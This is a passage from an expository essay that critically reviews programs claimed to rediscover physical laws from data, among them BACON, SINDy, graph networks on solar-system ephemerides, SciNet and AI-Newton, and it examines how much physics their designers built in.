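Heeffer asks why BACON didn't find this quadratic formula, and answers that its makers had set up the rules to find Kepler's. He is right that three points can't decide between the two, but data on the real planets can, since the quadratic gives Mercury a year of about minus eight days. The rules also weren't made only for Kepler's law. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) lists the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law among the other laws the program recovered. Coulomb's law has the same form as Newton's law of gravitation, with electric charges in place of masses, so BACON could presumably have recovered Newton's formula from a table of masses, distances and forces.

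Heeffer's historical objections are stronger. Kepler had the figures he needed for seventeen years before he found the period law in 1618, and he was looking for musical and geometrical harmonies at the time, so BACON isn't a model of how he worked.

Heeffer also shows how data can mislead a program like this. In the second century the astronomer Ptolemy made a table of how light bends when it enters water. The true law relates the sines of the two angles, and BACON's makers gave it the sines. When Heeffer fitted a curve to Ptolemy's own figures, he found that a quadratic matched every one of them:

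r = 0.825 i − 0.0025 i²

Here i is the angle of the arriving light and r the angle of the refracted light, both in degrees. Each increase of 10° in i adds half a degree less to r than the one before. Heeffer thinks Ptolemy had adjusted his measurements to fit this pattern, which Babylonian astronomers had used for their tables. If so, a program given Ptolemy's table would have recovered his adjustment instead of the law of refraction.

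BACON could also assign numbers to things that had only names. To study how hot and cold substances mix, it kept water in the first container, varied the substance in the second, and gave each substance a number that accounted for the final temperature. BACON had chosen these numbers to fit the experiments with water, but they also worked when mercury or alcohol replaced the water in the first container, which was not guaranteed. They were the specific heats: 1 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. A successor called FAHRENHEIT also looked for the limits of each law by changing a quantity in larger and larger steps until the law failed, then narrowing down the point of failure.

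### A claim of no prior physics

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) claimed that their program had found laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". They used motion-tracking software to record carts on springs and pendulums, including a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first. Then they used symbolic regression to look for combinations of the recorded variables that express a law, such as the conservation of energy.

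Staying constant isn't enough to make a combination interesting. The expression sin²x + cos²x always equals 1, whatever x is doing. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required each candidate to predict how fast one variable changes relative to another. For a cart on springs at position x with velocity v, the energy is proportional to v² + kx², where k depends on the springs and the cart. If this stays constant, small changes in x and v must satisfy

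2v dv + 2kx dx = 0

which means that dx/dv = −v/(kx). The tracking data give dx/dv directly, so the program can compare the two. The expression sin²x + cos²x makes no prediction about this ratio, so it fails.

Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that the choice of data strongly affected what the program found. With only the positions of a pendulum, it returned the equation of a circle. With velocities it returned energy laws, and with accelerations it returned Newton's second law for the cart and the single pendulum. For the double pendulum, data from fast, chaotic swings led to an approximate law of angular momentum, because gravity hardly matters at high speeds. Data from slow swings led to approximations that hold only for small angles. The program found the exact energy law when the researchers combined the two kinds of data. It also returned about ten formulas for each system, and a person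 chose the final one.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, challenged the claim about prior knowledge. They had submitted a critique to Science, the journal that published the original paper, which rejected it. They showed that the published scoring formula for systems with more than two variables gives every candidate the same perfect score. It uses the measured ratio to calculate the candidate's prediction, which then always equals the measured ratio. They inferred that the program must have used a different formula, one that favours a function f when

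v ∂f/∂x + a ∂f/∂v = 0

where a is the acceleration, ∂f/∂x is how fast f changes as x alone changes, and ∂f/∂v is the same for v. A system's energy satisfies this equation because of Hamilton's equations, a version of mechanics that derives motion from energy. If the sign between the terms is a minus, the equation becomes Newton's second law for simple systems. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the scoring had physics in it all along.

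For a single cart, this conclusion seems too strong. The left side is the rate at which f changes over time, so the equation only requires f to be constant, and that requirement doesn't depend on mechanics. Hillar and Sommer's argument is stronger when there is more than one moving part. Suppose a spring joins two equal carts with velocities v₁ and v₂. Their total momentum is proportional to v₁ + v₂ and never changes, but when we put it into the equation for the first cart alone, the left side is a₁, which isn't zero. The energy satisfies the equation for each cart separately. A program that scored candidates this way would therefore prefer energy to momentum for reasons that come from mechanics. But the real program did find the approximate law of angular momentum, so the reconstruction may not exactly match the scoring it used.

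### SINDy's list of candidates

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy, the method that de Silva and colleagues later applied to falling balls. Brunton and colleagues write that SINDy's only assumption about the form of the law is that just a few terms matter.

As with the falling balls, SINDy fits a weighted sum of candidate terms and drops those with small weights. The user supplies the library of candidates, which might include a constant, x, y, x², xy and sin x. The user also sets the cutoff for a small weight, and can choose it by finding where extra terms stop improving predictions much on held-back data.

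The method recovered the Lorenz equations. It also recovered the equations for the whirlpools that form when a fluid flows past an obstacle, which had taken experts nearly thirty years to work out.

The library is a second assumption, though, and gravitation shows how much it matters. In units where the Sun's pull is 1/r², a planet's acceleration in the x direction is −x/r³. Suppose the library contains all products of x and y up to the third degree, as it might if nobody had thought about gravity. It doesn't contain x/r³, but over the range of Mars's distances from the Sun (1.38 to 1.67 AU), the formula

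x″ = −x (0.728 − 0.187 r²)

is accurate to within 5%. Because r² = x² + y², this has just three terms, in x, x³ and xy². It is short and fits fairly well, but beyond about 2 AU it has the Sun repelling the planets.

If the user adds x/r³ to the library of candidate terms, that single term fits perfectly. Adding only that term means guessing the answer, but the user could instead add x/r, x/r², x/r³ and x/r⁴ and see which one fits best. That assumes only that the force points along the line to the Sun and depends on a whole-number power of the distance.

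SINDy also needs rates of change, and Brunton and colleagues explain why they want equations that contain them by comparing Kepler with Newton. Kepler's ellipses describe where the planets go, but not what a planet would do if something pushed it. Newton's equations describe both, which is why engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the Moon.

### Thirty-one bodies and one number each

The most complete recovery of the law of gravitation so far comes from Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kg) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, taken from HORIZONS, an online service run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They trained their model on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for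 testing.

Their model is a graph network, a neural network whose structure follows a diagram of dots and connecting lines. Each body is a dot, and a line joins every pair of bodies, which makes 465 lines. Every body also has one adjustable number, which the researchers call a scalar. The network calculates accelerations in four steps:

1. For each pair, a neural network takes the displacement from one body to the other, along with their two scalars, and outputs an arrow that plays the part of a force.
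2. The other body in the pair gets the same arrow reversed, as Newton's third law requires.
3. The model adds up all the arrows acting on each body.
4. It divides the total by the body's scalar to get an acceleration, as in F = ma.

Training adjusts the network's weights and the scalars together until the predicted accelerations match the data. The Sun's scalar stays at 1 because doubling every scalar and every force would leave the accelerations unchanged.

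The third law lets the model find masses. Jupiter accelerates towards the Sun about 1,047 times as much as the Sun accelerates towards Jupiter. Since the model has to use a force of the same strength on both, it can match both accelerations only by giving Jupiter a scalar about 1/1,047 as large as the Sun's. Newton also applied the third law to gravitational attraction, and Roger Cotes questioned that step.

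After training, the squared relative error in the accelerations averaged about 0.2% on the held-back years, so the accelerations themselves were typically off by 4% or 5%. These errors made the simulated orbits drift away from the true ones after several months.

The researchers then applied PySR to 500 of the forces that the network had calculated. It could use the two scalars, the displacement, the distance, and the four operations of arithmetic. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

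F = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement, so that the force falls off as 1/r². The formula predicted orbits better than the network that had produced it, because the search for a short formula had removed most of the network's errors.

Finally, the researchers replaced the neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses. It isn't clear whether these percentages are errors in the masses or in their logarithms, which the network used. If they are errors in the logarithms, a 1.6% error for a mass of 10⁻⁸ Suns would put the mass off by a factor of about 1.3.

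Some masses stayed uncertain because a body's mass cancels out of its own motion and shows up only in how it pulls on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, the moons of Mars were too light to be in the data, and small moons such as Saturn's Hyperion and Neptune's Nereid have little effect on other bodies. The errors were largest for bodies like these, and the pattern was clearer after refitting.

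The researchers built in a good deal besides the second and third laws. The network took in distances as logarithms and gave the size of the force as an exponential, which turns any power law into a straight line, as in the example of Saturn and Neptune. It received only the bodies' positions relative to one another. The researchers also rotated the whole system at random during training so that no direction in space was special. They say the rediscovery was possible only because of such assumptions, but they didn't tell the program the exponent, the masses, or how the force depends on the masses.

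### Positions that somebody had calculated

Lemos and colleagues present this as learning from real observations, but JPL calculated the half-hourly positions they used, which go back to 1980. *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (Zhong, Miller and Maggioni, 2021), which uses data from the same service, describes the calculation. JPL produces ephemerides, which are tables of where celestial bodies are at given times, by solving equations of motion for the Sun, the planets, the Moon and Pluto. The equations contain Newton's inverse-square pull, corrections from general relativity, the pulls of the three large asteroids Ceres, Pallas and Vesta, the effect of 297 smaller asteroids on the Earth, the Moon and Mars, and extra physics for the Moon. JPL designed the model to match real observations as closely as possible.

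The program therefore recovered an inverse-square law from positions that JPL had calculated using one. This is only partly circular, because JPL's equations track the real planets well enough for NASA to use them on space missions, so a perfect observer would have recorded nearly the same positions. If gravity were an inverse-cube force, those equations would have failed, and HORIZONS would use different ones.

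But astronomers had already done most of the difficult work. They had turned directions into distances, as Kepler did for Mars, filled the gaps between observations, removed most of the measurement error, and identified the attracting bodies. The original observations would still contain any unnoticed departure from the equations, but a program given only the calculated positions couldn't find it. Ptolemy's refraction table had the same defect, and in his case the formula was wrong.

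The recovered law is also less accurate than the equations used to produce the data. Those equations include relativistic corrections, but the corrections change the planets' accelerations by less than one part in a million, far too little to detect with a network whose errors are several percent.

### No masses and no formula

Zhong and colleagues built in less physics. They assumed that each body's acceleration is a sum of contributions from the other bodies, that each contribution points along the line between the two, and that its strength depends only on the distance between them. They didn't use masses, require the two bodies in a pair to pull on each other equally hard, or assume a formula for how the pull varies with distance.

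One study fitted a separate smooth curve, made of 90 joined pieces, for each body's pull on each other body, such as the Sun's pull on Mars. The Sun, the eight planets and the Moon require 90 curves, with about 8,500 adjustable numbers in total. Newton's law needs only ten, one for each body's mass multiplied by G. The data were daily positions from 1500 to 1999, and the first 450 years were used for training. Neptune was not discovered until 1846, so its daily positions before then must have been calculated rather than observed.

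The fitted curves were very close to Newton's law, differing from it by around one part in 100,000 for the Sun's pull on the planets. Zhong and colleagues then compared their model with Newton's law and with the Einstein–Infeld–Hoffmann equations, which approximate general relativity for several bodies. On most measures, including overall position error, their model was the closest of the three to the JPL data. The table shows how fast the point of each planet's orbit closest to the Sun moves around the Sun, in arcseconds per century.

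| Planet | JPL data | Fitted curves | Relativistic equations | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 576.6 | 567.3 | 569.5 | 533.4 |
| Mars | 1,520 | 1,500 | 1,520 | 1,520 |

For Mercury, the curves account for about 34 of the 43 arcseconds that Newton's law misses. Newton's law is closer for Mars, although Zhong and colleagues write that their model outperforms it in all cases. They also report that their model is more accurate than the relativistic equations for the Moon. But their JPL figure for the Moon is more than twice what its known advance of about 3° per revolution implies, so they may have estimated that figure incorrectly.

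The Mercury result is weaker than it looks. Zhong and colleagues chose the number of pieces in the curves partly by checking how well each choice reproduced Mercury's orbit, so the orbit isn't an independent test. Each pair of bodies also has its own curve, so the model can make a small adjustment for Mercury, much as Asaph Hall did with his exponent, without affecting any other planet. And JPL's own equations include the relativistic ones, so a model that gets closer to the JPL data than the relativistic equations do may be absorbing the effects of asteroids, Pluto and the Moon's extra physics.

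The 90 curves aren't yet a law of gravitation. The curve for the Sun's pull on Mercury covers only the distances that Mercury reaches, and no curve covers a newly discovered comet. To generalize, Zhong and colleagues assumed that each curve is a single function, shared by all the bodies, multiplied by a number specific to the attracting body. The Sun's pull on the different planets fell on one shared curve, as Newton had inferred from the period law. When they assumed that this curve was some power of the distance, the inverse square fitted best. The numbers then gave the masses of most of the bodies to about two digits.

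### Physics or good method?

Researchers arguably engineered these successes, since they already knew the answer and gave each program a structure that suited it, leaving the program to fill in the rest. Nemenman describes this more kindly, praising AI Feynman as an example of how knowing what kind of law to expect can strengthen a brute-force search.

Much of this structure is arguably just good scientific method. Human scientists also have to learn to prefer simple explanations, and Newton's rule against unnecessary causes in the *Principia* doesn't diminish his achievement. Lemos and colleagues, who include PySR's author Miles Cranmer, similarly say that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some constraints, since even an equation of motion requires the concepts of space and time.

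The built-in assumptions differ in how widely they apply. A preference for short formulas or few terms would be as useful in biology as in astronomy. So would requiring one law to cover every case, which removed the spurious height terms from de Silva and colleagues' models of falling balls. Newton's second and third laws are specific to mechanics, but they apply to springs and colliding carts as well as planets. A few assumptions are specific to gravitation, such as the correct units for G, or an extra input equal to a mass times the displacement divided by r³.

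By this standard, Lemos and colleagues built a lot of mechanics into their program but very little gravitation. The same network would presumably have learned an inverse-cube force if the planets had moved under one. So the inverse square was a real finding, while Newton's second and third laws of motion were not, because they were built in.

A preference for short formulas doesn't seem to be enough. Vafa's group applied PySR, which has that preference, to their transformer's forces and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Lemos and colleagues applied it to their graph network, which had Newton's second and third laws built in, and got the right one. The transformer also had worse data, with rounded positions and no pull between the planets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the built-in laws. Training the graph network with those laws removed one at a time would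 be a better test. Zhong and colleagues' curves came close to Newton's without the third law, which suggests that the graph network could also recover the law of gravitation without it if the data were good enough.

Assumptions from mechanics can also rule out the correct law. The network that Lemos and colleagues built calculates forces from displacements and scalars, so it can't represent a force that depends on velocity. The relativistic corrections in JPL's equations do depend on velocity, so the network could never have found them, however accurate the data or long the training. Zhong and colleagues' curves have the same limitation, although they can imitate part of the effect for one planet at a time. A preference for simplicity doesn't exclude general relativity, though it may make the theory slower to find.

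None of these programs meets Derman's challenge to find the law of force and the law of motion together. The two applied to the solar system had a built-in assumption that accelerations are what need explaining, an idea Newton had to work out partly for himself.

| Program | Data | What people supplied | What the program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | Tables of measured or invented values | The columns, rules for forming ratios and products, a tolerance | Kepler's period law, Coulomb's law, specific heats |
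| Schmidt and Lipson's program | Recorded motions of carts and pendulums | Which variables to use, a score based on rates of change (possibly with mechanics implicit in it), the final choice of formula | Energy laws and equations of motion |
| SINDy | Variables and their rates of change | The library of candidate terms, the assumption that few of them matter | Which terms matter, and their weights |
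| AI Feynman | A million rows calculated from Newton's formula | The columns and, in the main test, the units of G | The formula for the force, though the units already implied the inverse square |
| Lemos and colleagues' graph network | 30 years of calculated positions for 31 bodies | The second and third laws, forces that depend on displacement and add up, logarithms of distances, a preference for short formulas | The inverse square, the product of the masses, and most of the relative masses |
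| Zhong and colleagues' curves | 450 years of calculated positions for 10 bodies | Accelerations as sums of pulls along the lines between bodies; later, one shared power law | 90 curves close to Newton's law; later, the exponent and most of the masses |

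## Can a program invent the quantities a law is written in?

Nearly all the programs described so far started with quantities that people had chosen. BACON was given distances and periods, and AI Feynman was given a column of forces. The graph network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the solar system worked out the masses, but its designers had already built in a place for them.

Raw records contain no forces or masses. A video, for instance, contains only the colours of pixels. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that a camera filming a pendulum at 128 × 128 pixels in three colours records 49,152 numbers per frame. Yet two numbers describe the pendulum completely: the angle of its arm, θ, and the rate at which that angle changes, ω. A single frame doesn't contain ω, because a still picture doesn't show movement.

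Other pairs of numbers would do just as well. In suitable units, θ + ω and θ − ω carry the same information as θ and ω, and anyone can convert between them by adding and subtracting. (Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as another pair, but those don't quite work. Both are the same whether the pendulum is rising or falling through a given height, so they leave its next position open.)

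A program that predicts perfectly with one pair could therefore predict perfectly with countless others, so accuracy doesn't determine which it should use. A preference for short formulas doesn't determine this either, because a formula's length depends on the vocabulary. Newton's law is short when written with r but takes 29 symbols when written with coordinates. The designer has to supply some other rule for choosing quantities, and the result depends heavily on that rule.

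### Squeezing observations through a narrow layer

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, modelled their network, SciNet, on what a physicist does. Someone who watches a particle move at constant speed can write down its starting position and its speed, throw away the observations, and still work out where the particle will be later. SciNet copies this in four steps:

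1. A neural network called the encoder takes in the observations.
2. It passes its results to a narrow layer, which has only a few units.
3. Another network, the decoder, receives the numbers in the narrow layer and a question, such as a future time.
4. The decoder gives an answer, and training adjusts both networks until the answers are right.

The decoder does not receive the observations, so any information it uses from them must pass through the narrow layer. The researchers can then compare the numbers in that layer with quantities that physicists use.

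In one test, the network received 50 positions of a damped pendulum and had to predict later ones. It used only two of its three available units, and one represented the strength of the restoring force while the other represented the damping. Training had encouraged the units to be statistically independent, so the network separated the two properties that Iten and colleagues had varied independently while keeping the mass, amplitude and starting phase fixed. They acknowledge that their results assume uncorrelated sampling of this kind.

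In another test, a free ball hit a ball on the end of a rotating rod. The network received the paths of both balls before the collision, and the question included the free ball's path afterwards. The network had to predict where the ball on the rod would go, using a single unit. The unit stored the total angular momentum, a measure of rotation that the collision doesn't change. With both masses and the rod's length set to 1, this equals ω − v, where ω is now the rod's rate of turning and v is the free ball's sideways speed. The rate after the collision is

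ω′ = (ω − v) + v′

The question supplies v′, so ω − v is the only information the network needs about what happened before. Any one-unit network that answered accurately would have to store ω − v in some form. The network did find this quantity from data, but the researchers had set a question that required it.

SciNet's best-known result concerns the planets. The researchers simulated the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth for 3,665 weeks of Copernicus's lifetime. Given the two directions at one time, the network had to predict them for up to 50 weeks ahead. Its narrow layer had two units, and the network could only add a constant to each from one week to the next. The network's typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle, and the two units held combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues compare this with Copernicus's conclusion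 that the planets go round the Sun.

The comparison seems too generous. The simulation put both planets on circular orbits at constant speed, so the Earth's angle grew by 6.9° every week and Mars's by 3.7°. A network that can only add constants has to find quantities that grow steadily, and in this simulation those were the two angles. The real Mars gets up to nearly 11° ahead of or behind steady motion. With real orbits, the same restriction would have favoured something like Kepler's area law.

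One of the two angles in SciNet's narrow layer was also in the input, because the Earth as seen from the Sun is exactly opposite the Sun as seen from the Earth. The network only had to construct the angle for Mars. The two angles also don't imply that the Sun is at the centre, because they can equally describe the simplest form of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. In that system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves round the Earth on a large one. Mars's angle as seen from the Sun fixes the small circle's position on the large one, and the Sun's direction fixes Mars's position on the small circle.

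The error is also large by astronomers' standards. A limit of 0.4% of a circle is about 86 arcminutes, more than ten times the eight-arcminute error that made Kepler give up on his circular orbit.

SciNet can also indicate how many quantities are needed to describe a system. Its errors fell until the narrow layer had two units for a qubit, the simplest quantum system, and six for a pair of qubits. Both numbers agree with quantum theory. When the researchers left out some kinds of measurement, the errors stayed high however many units they added, so errors that stay high can be a sign of incomplete data.

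### Counting the variables in a video

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate, directly from video, how many variables a system needs. They first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, passing the information through a layer much smaller than the image but larger than necessary. The layer's values at each moment of the video are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The program then counted how many other points lay within a small distance of each point. This count grows as the distance to the power d, where d is the number of variables the system needs. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the count if the points lie along a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. Another network then compressed the layer to d numbers.

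A double pendulum needs four variables: two angles and their rates of change. The program estimated 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave 4 instead of 5. The pairing rule comes from mechanics, so their claim to have used no prior knowledge of the physics isn't quite right.

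In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) reran the method on the same videos and compared it with a new method. Hod Lipson co-wrote both studies and had earlier worked with Michael Schmidt on finding laws from pendulum data.

| Video | True number | Original study | Old method, rerun | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
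| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer (a waving inflatable figure) | Unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | Unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The new method does very well on videos where the answer is known. For the other videos, estimates vary so much between studies that it's hard to trust any of them yet. Columbia Engineering reported that the old program gave the same number each time it restarted, but that shows only that one version of the method is consistent.

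The program's variables were hard to interpret. Two of the four for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but none fitted well. The program also produced different variables after every restart.

The four variables did contain some of the right information. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on 30% of the data to convert them into familiar ones. It recovered the arms' angles with errors of about 10°, and their rates of change with errors of about 88° and 127° per second. But only someone who already knows the familiar variables can run that test.

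When Zhang and colleagues used symbolic regression on the old program's variables, no formula in terms of angles and their rates of change fitted them. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise describes the states of such variables as "highly disorganized" unless training includes extra constraints. The new method adds one: it penalises variables that jump from frame to frame. It also trains a small network to predict how they change. With these additions, symbolic regression could find formulas for the variables. One of the two for a single pendulum was approximately

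z = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

This is a clear improvement because it depends only on the angle. Smoothness is also a fair assumption, since it would apply as well to a chemical reaction as to a pendulum. But nobody would want to write a law in terms of z, and the search could find this formula only because the researchers supplied θ. They had no such variable to supply for the lava lamp.

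Better variables of this kind still wouldn't give us Newton's law, because they describe only what changes in the video. Describing a planet on a fixed ellipse takes one number, its position along the orbit. Describing different orbits round one star, all in the same plane, would take four, two for position and two for velocity. The star's mass would matter only if it varied between videos, and force would never be necessary, because the positions and masses determine it. Physicists use force because the same concept works for planets, springs and falling stones. A program that studies one system at a time wouldn't get that benefit from inventing it.

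### AI-Newton's store of concepts

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that studies many experiments together and keeps what it finds for use in later ones. The system writes its concepts and laws as formulas in a formal language instead of leaving them in a network's weights.

The language starts with three types of object: balls, springs and inclined planes. It has terms for the positions of balls, the distances between them, the lengths of springs and the time on a clock, but none for velocity, mass, force or energy. It allows algebra and differentiation, so it can express rates of change.

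The program can add three kinds of concept. Dynamical concepts, such as velocity, may change during an experiment. Universal constants, such as G, are the same everywhere. Intrinsic concepts, such as mass, belong to a particular object, and the program stores them together with a way of measuring them. In one run it might define a ball's mass as the distance the ball stretches a certain spring when hung from it. If a later experiment involves the ball's mass, the program goes back to the hanging experiment to get it.

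Laws are either specific to one experiment or general. The program looks for them in repeated trials, each with four steps:

1. Choose an experiment and a few concepts. A recommendation system favours choices that look promising but also tries neglected ones. Trials have a short time limit at first, which rises when the program stops making progress.
2. Search for relations among the concepts that hold in the experiment. If a general law fails there, try to repair it by adding simple terms.
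3. Use algebra to remove laws that follow from others, and check which features of the experiment each result depends on.
4. Store the rest. If a quantity stays constant throughout the experiment, it becomes a new concept. If a specific law also holds in several other experiments, it becomes a general law.

The repair step leads to energy conservation. When balls collide elastically, the program finds that their total kinetic energy stays the same. With a spring, kinetic energy changes, so the program adds a term that depends on the spring's stretch, the elastic potential energy. Gravity near the ground needs a term that depends on height, and gravity between bodies in space needs one that depends on the distance between them.

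Suppose, for example, that a light body falls towards a heavy one from rest at distance 4, in units where GM is 1. Then v² is 0 at the start, 0.5 at distance 2 and 1.5 at distance 1. Subtracting 2/r gives −0.5 each time, so v² − 2/r is conserved. For two bodies with any masses, the term subtracted from the kinetic energy is proportional to m₁m₂/r. Its rate of change with distance is proportional to m₁m₂/r², which is the force in Newton's law of gravitation.

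The program reaches the second law by a similar series of repairs. For a ball near the ground with a spring attached, the law is that mass times acceleration, plus the rates at which the gravitational and spring potential energies change with position, equals zero. Force therefore appears as a rate of change of energy, whereas Newton started with force.

Fang and colleagues tested the program on 46 simulated experiments with random measurement errors, ranging from single balls in free motion to four balls joined by four springs, and including orbits. Within 1,200 trials, the program found on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. The laws included Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation, though the program's versions differ from the usual ones by a factor of 2. This is harmless, since mv² is conserved whenever ½mv² is. The order of discovery varied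 across ten runs. Removing some experiments at random changed how long the program took but didn't stop it finding the important laws, unless the removed experiments were among the very simplest.

Peking University, where the researchers work, says the program derived a ball's mass from the second law. In the paper, however, the program can define mass from a spring before it has any second law, which makes the result more interesting.

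### What the language and the experiments supply

Fang and colleagues say that AI-Newton has no prior physical knowledge. It isn't told any of the laws, but its design includes a good deal that helps it find them:

- **Types of object.** Planets and stars count as balls, so a law about every ball already covers both the heavens and the Earth.
- **Intrinsic concepts.** The program has a ready-made place for a property that a body keeps from one experiment to the next. Biener and Smeenk's account of the *Principia* suggests that even Newton had trouble with this idea.
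- **Conservation.** Turning whatever stays constant into a concept is a good way to find energy and momentum.
- **Repair by adding terms.** This works because the energies of springs and of gravity do add up.
- **Clean experiments.** The only forces are those of springs and gravity. There is no air resistance like the one that confused the fits to balls falling from a bridge, and no electric charge.
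- **Positions in space.** The program receives coordinates, which Kepler had to work out from directions.

The way the program measures mass is a bigger advantage than any of these. Orbits alone can't separate G from the mass of the attracting body. AI-Newton avoids this problem by measuring mass in a separate experiment. Applied to a star, its definition of mass would require hanging the star from a spring, which can be done in a simulation but was impossible for Newton.

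The program can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. The stretch of a hanging spring measures how strongly gravity pulls the ball (its gravitational mass), and the rate of oscillation measures how hard the ball is to accelerate (its inertial mass). The program finds that the two always agree and keeps only one. Newton tested the same agreement with pendulums of gold and wood, and he could have found a difference. The program could only find that the two were equal, because its simulated world already followed Newtonian mechanics, in which a body has a single mass.

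Even so, mass was not a column in the program's data, and the program found a way to measure it and used the result to state laws about other systems. Mass is therefore a more substantial invention than SciNet's angle for Mars, which the rule about adding constants nearly forced, and more useful than the unexplained variables from the double pendulum. But the designers had built a world in which mass existed and chosen experiments that reveal it, so the quantity was new only to the program.

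AI-Newton arrives at both a force law and a law of motion, which brings it closer than any earlier program to what Derman called a fantasy. But Derman wanted a program to start from Kepler's laws, and AI-Newton worked from springs and collisions as well as orbits. Its laws also have separate terms for gravity near the ground and gravity in space. Joining them would take something like Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone.

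Fang and colleagues don't discuss many of the 90 or so concepts. Some of these are just components, since the program has no vectors and treats the velocities in the x, y and z directions as different concepts. If any of the others simplified the laws in a way no textbook does, it would be much better evidence of invention than mass is.

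## What changes when the learner chooses its own experiments?

AI-Newton could pick which experiment to study next. Most machine-learning models can't ask for different data, and in *If Van der Waals was a neural network* Hosu complains about this and offers two reasons for it. The first is that researchers had done little work on models that can infer what data they need. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, came closest, but it needs a huge number of attempts. A program can easily play millions of rounds of a video game, but nobody will run millions of particle-collider experiments on its instructions. The second is that few scientists, in Hosu's view, would agree to collect data for a machine. Each problem makes the other worse, because nobody builds models that ask for data if nobody will collect it.

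### Separating laws that fit the same records

Suppose an astronomer has records of three stars pulling on identical small bodies. The stars have masses of 1, 2 and 4 and are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, respectively. In units where G is 1, the pulls are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula m/r² fits all three, but so does 1/r, which doesn't depend on the star's mass. More records won't help distinguish the formulas if the heavier stars are always proportionally further away.

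An experimenter who can double the mass and keep the distance the same can distinguish the two laws with one more measurement, because the pull doubles under the first law and doesn't change under the second. An astronomer relying on passive records could also distinguish them if a heavy star happened to be close by, but would have to wait for one. Setting the conditions also guards against influences nobody recorded. If the experimenter picks each mass by tossing a coin, an unnoticed draught or electric charge can vary with the masses only by chance.

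Some measurements are much more useful than others. Suppose the force is 1 at distance 1 and 1/4 at distance 2. The inverse-square law fits both values, but so does 4^(1−r), an exponential law under which the force falls to a quarter of its value with each extra unit of distance.

| Distance | 1/r² | 4^(1−r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
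| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.01 |

Repeating the measurements at 1 and 2 would not help, because both laws predict the same force there. If the instrument's error is 0.05 at every distance, readings at 1.5 or 4 barely separate the laws, but at 0.5 the predictions differ by 40 times the error. If the error is instead 5% of the reading, the best choice in the table is 10, where one law predicts about 2,600 times as much force as the other. The most informative next measurement therefore depends on the instrument as well as on the rival laws. A learner that chooses measurements this way needs at least two hypotheses, but they can all be wrong. For example, a reading of 3 at 0.5 would rule out both laws.

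### A robot that tested genes

A machine that chose its own experiments already existed when Hosu wrote. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that studied baker's yeast.

Biologists knew that enzymes had to be speeding up certain chemical reactions in yeast, but not which genes carried the instructions for those enzymes. Adam's software, which contained a logical model of yeast's chemistry, picked candidate genes by searching for yeast genes that resembled those known to make the same enzyme in other organisms. If a candidate was right, yeast without that gene would grow differently when given certain chemicals. The robot took a strain lacking the gene from a freezer, grew it alongside normal yeast, with and without the chemical, and measured the growth. It therefore varied the gene and the chemical separately, as the experimenter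 above varied mass without changing distance.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of them. King's group then confirmed some of its conclusions by hand, using more direct methods. A forerunner of Adam chose experiments by weighing the cost of each against what it would reveal. In 2004 the group reported that this system reached a given accuracy for about a third of the cost of always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random.

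Each of Adam's hypotheses had the form "this gene makes this enzyme". King and colleagues supplied that form and the model of yeast's chemistry, but they didn't know which hypotheses would turn out to be right.

### Choosing when to look

More recent tests use language-model agents, which work in steps. For example, an agent might request a measurement, read the result and then choose what to request next.

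*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) simulates pairs of stars orbiting each other. An agent can ask for the stars' positions at up to 100 times of its choice, and has to answer a question such as how heavy the larger star is. Like an astronomer, it can choose when to look but can't push a star or change a mass, so its data are observational.

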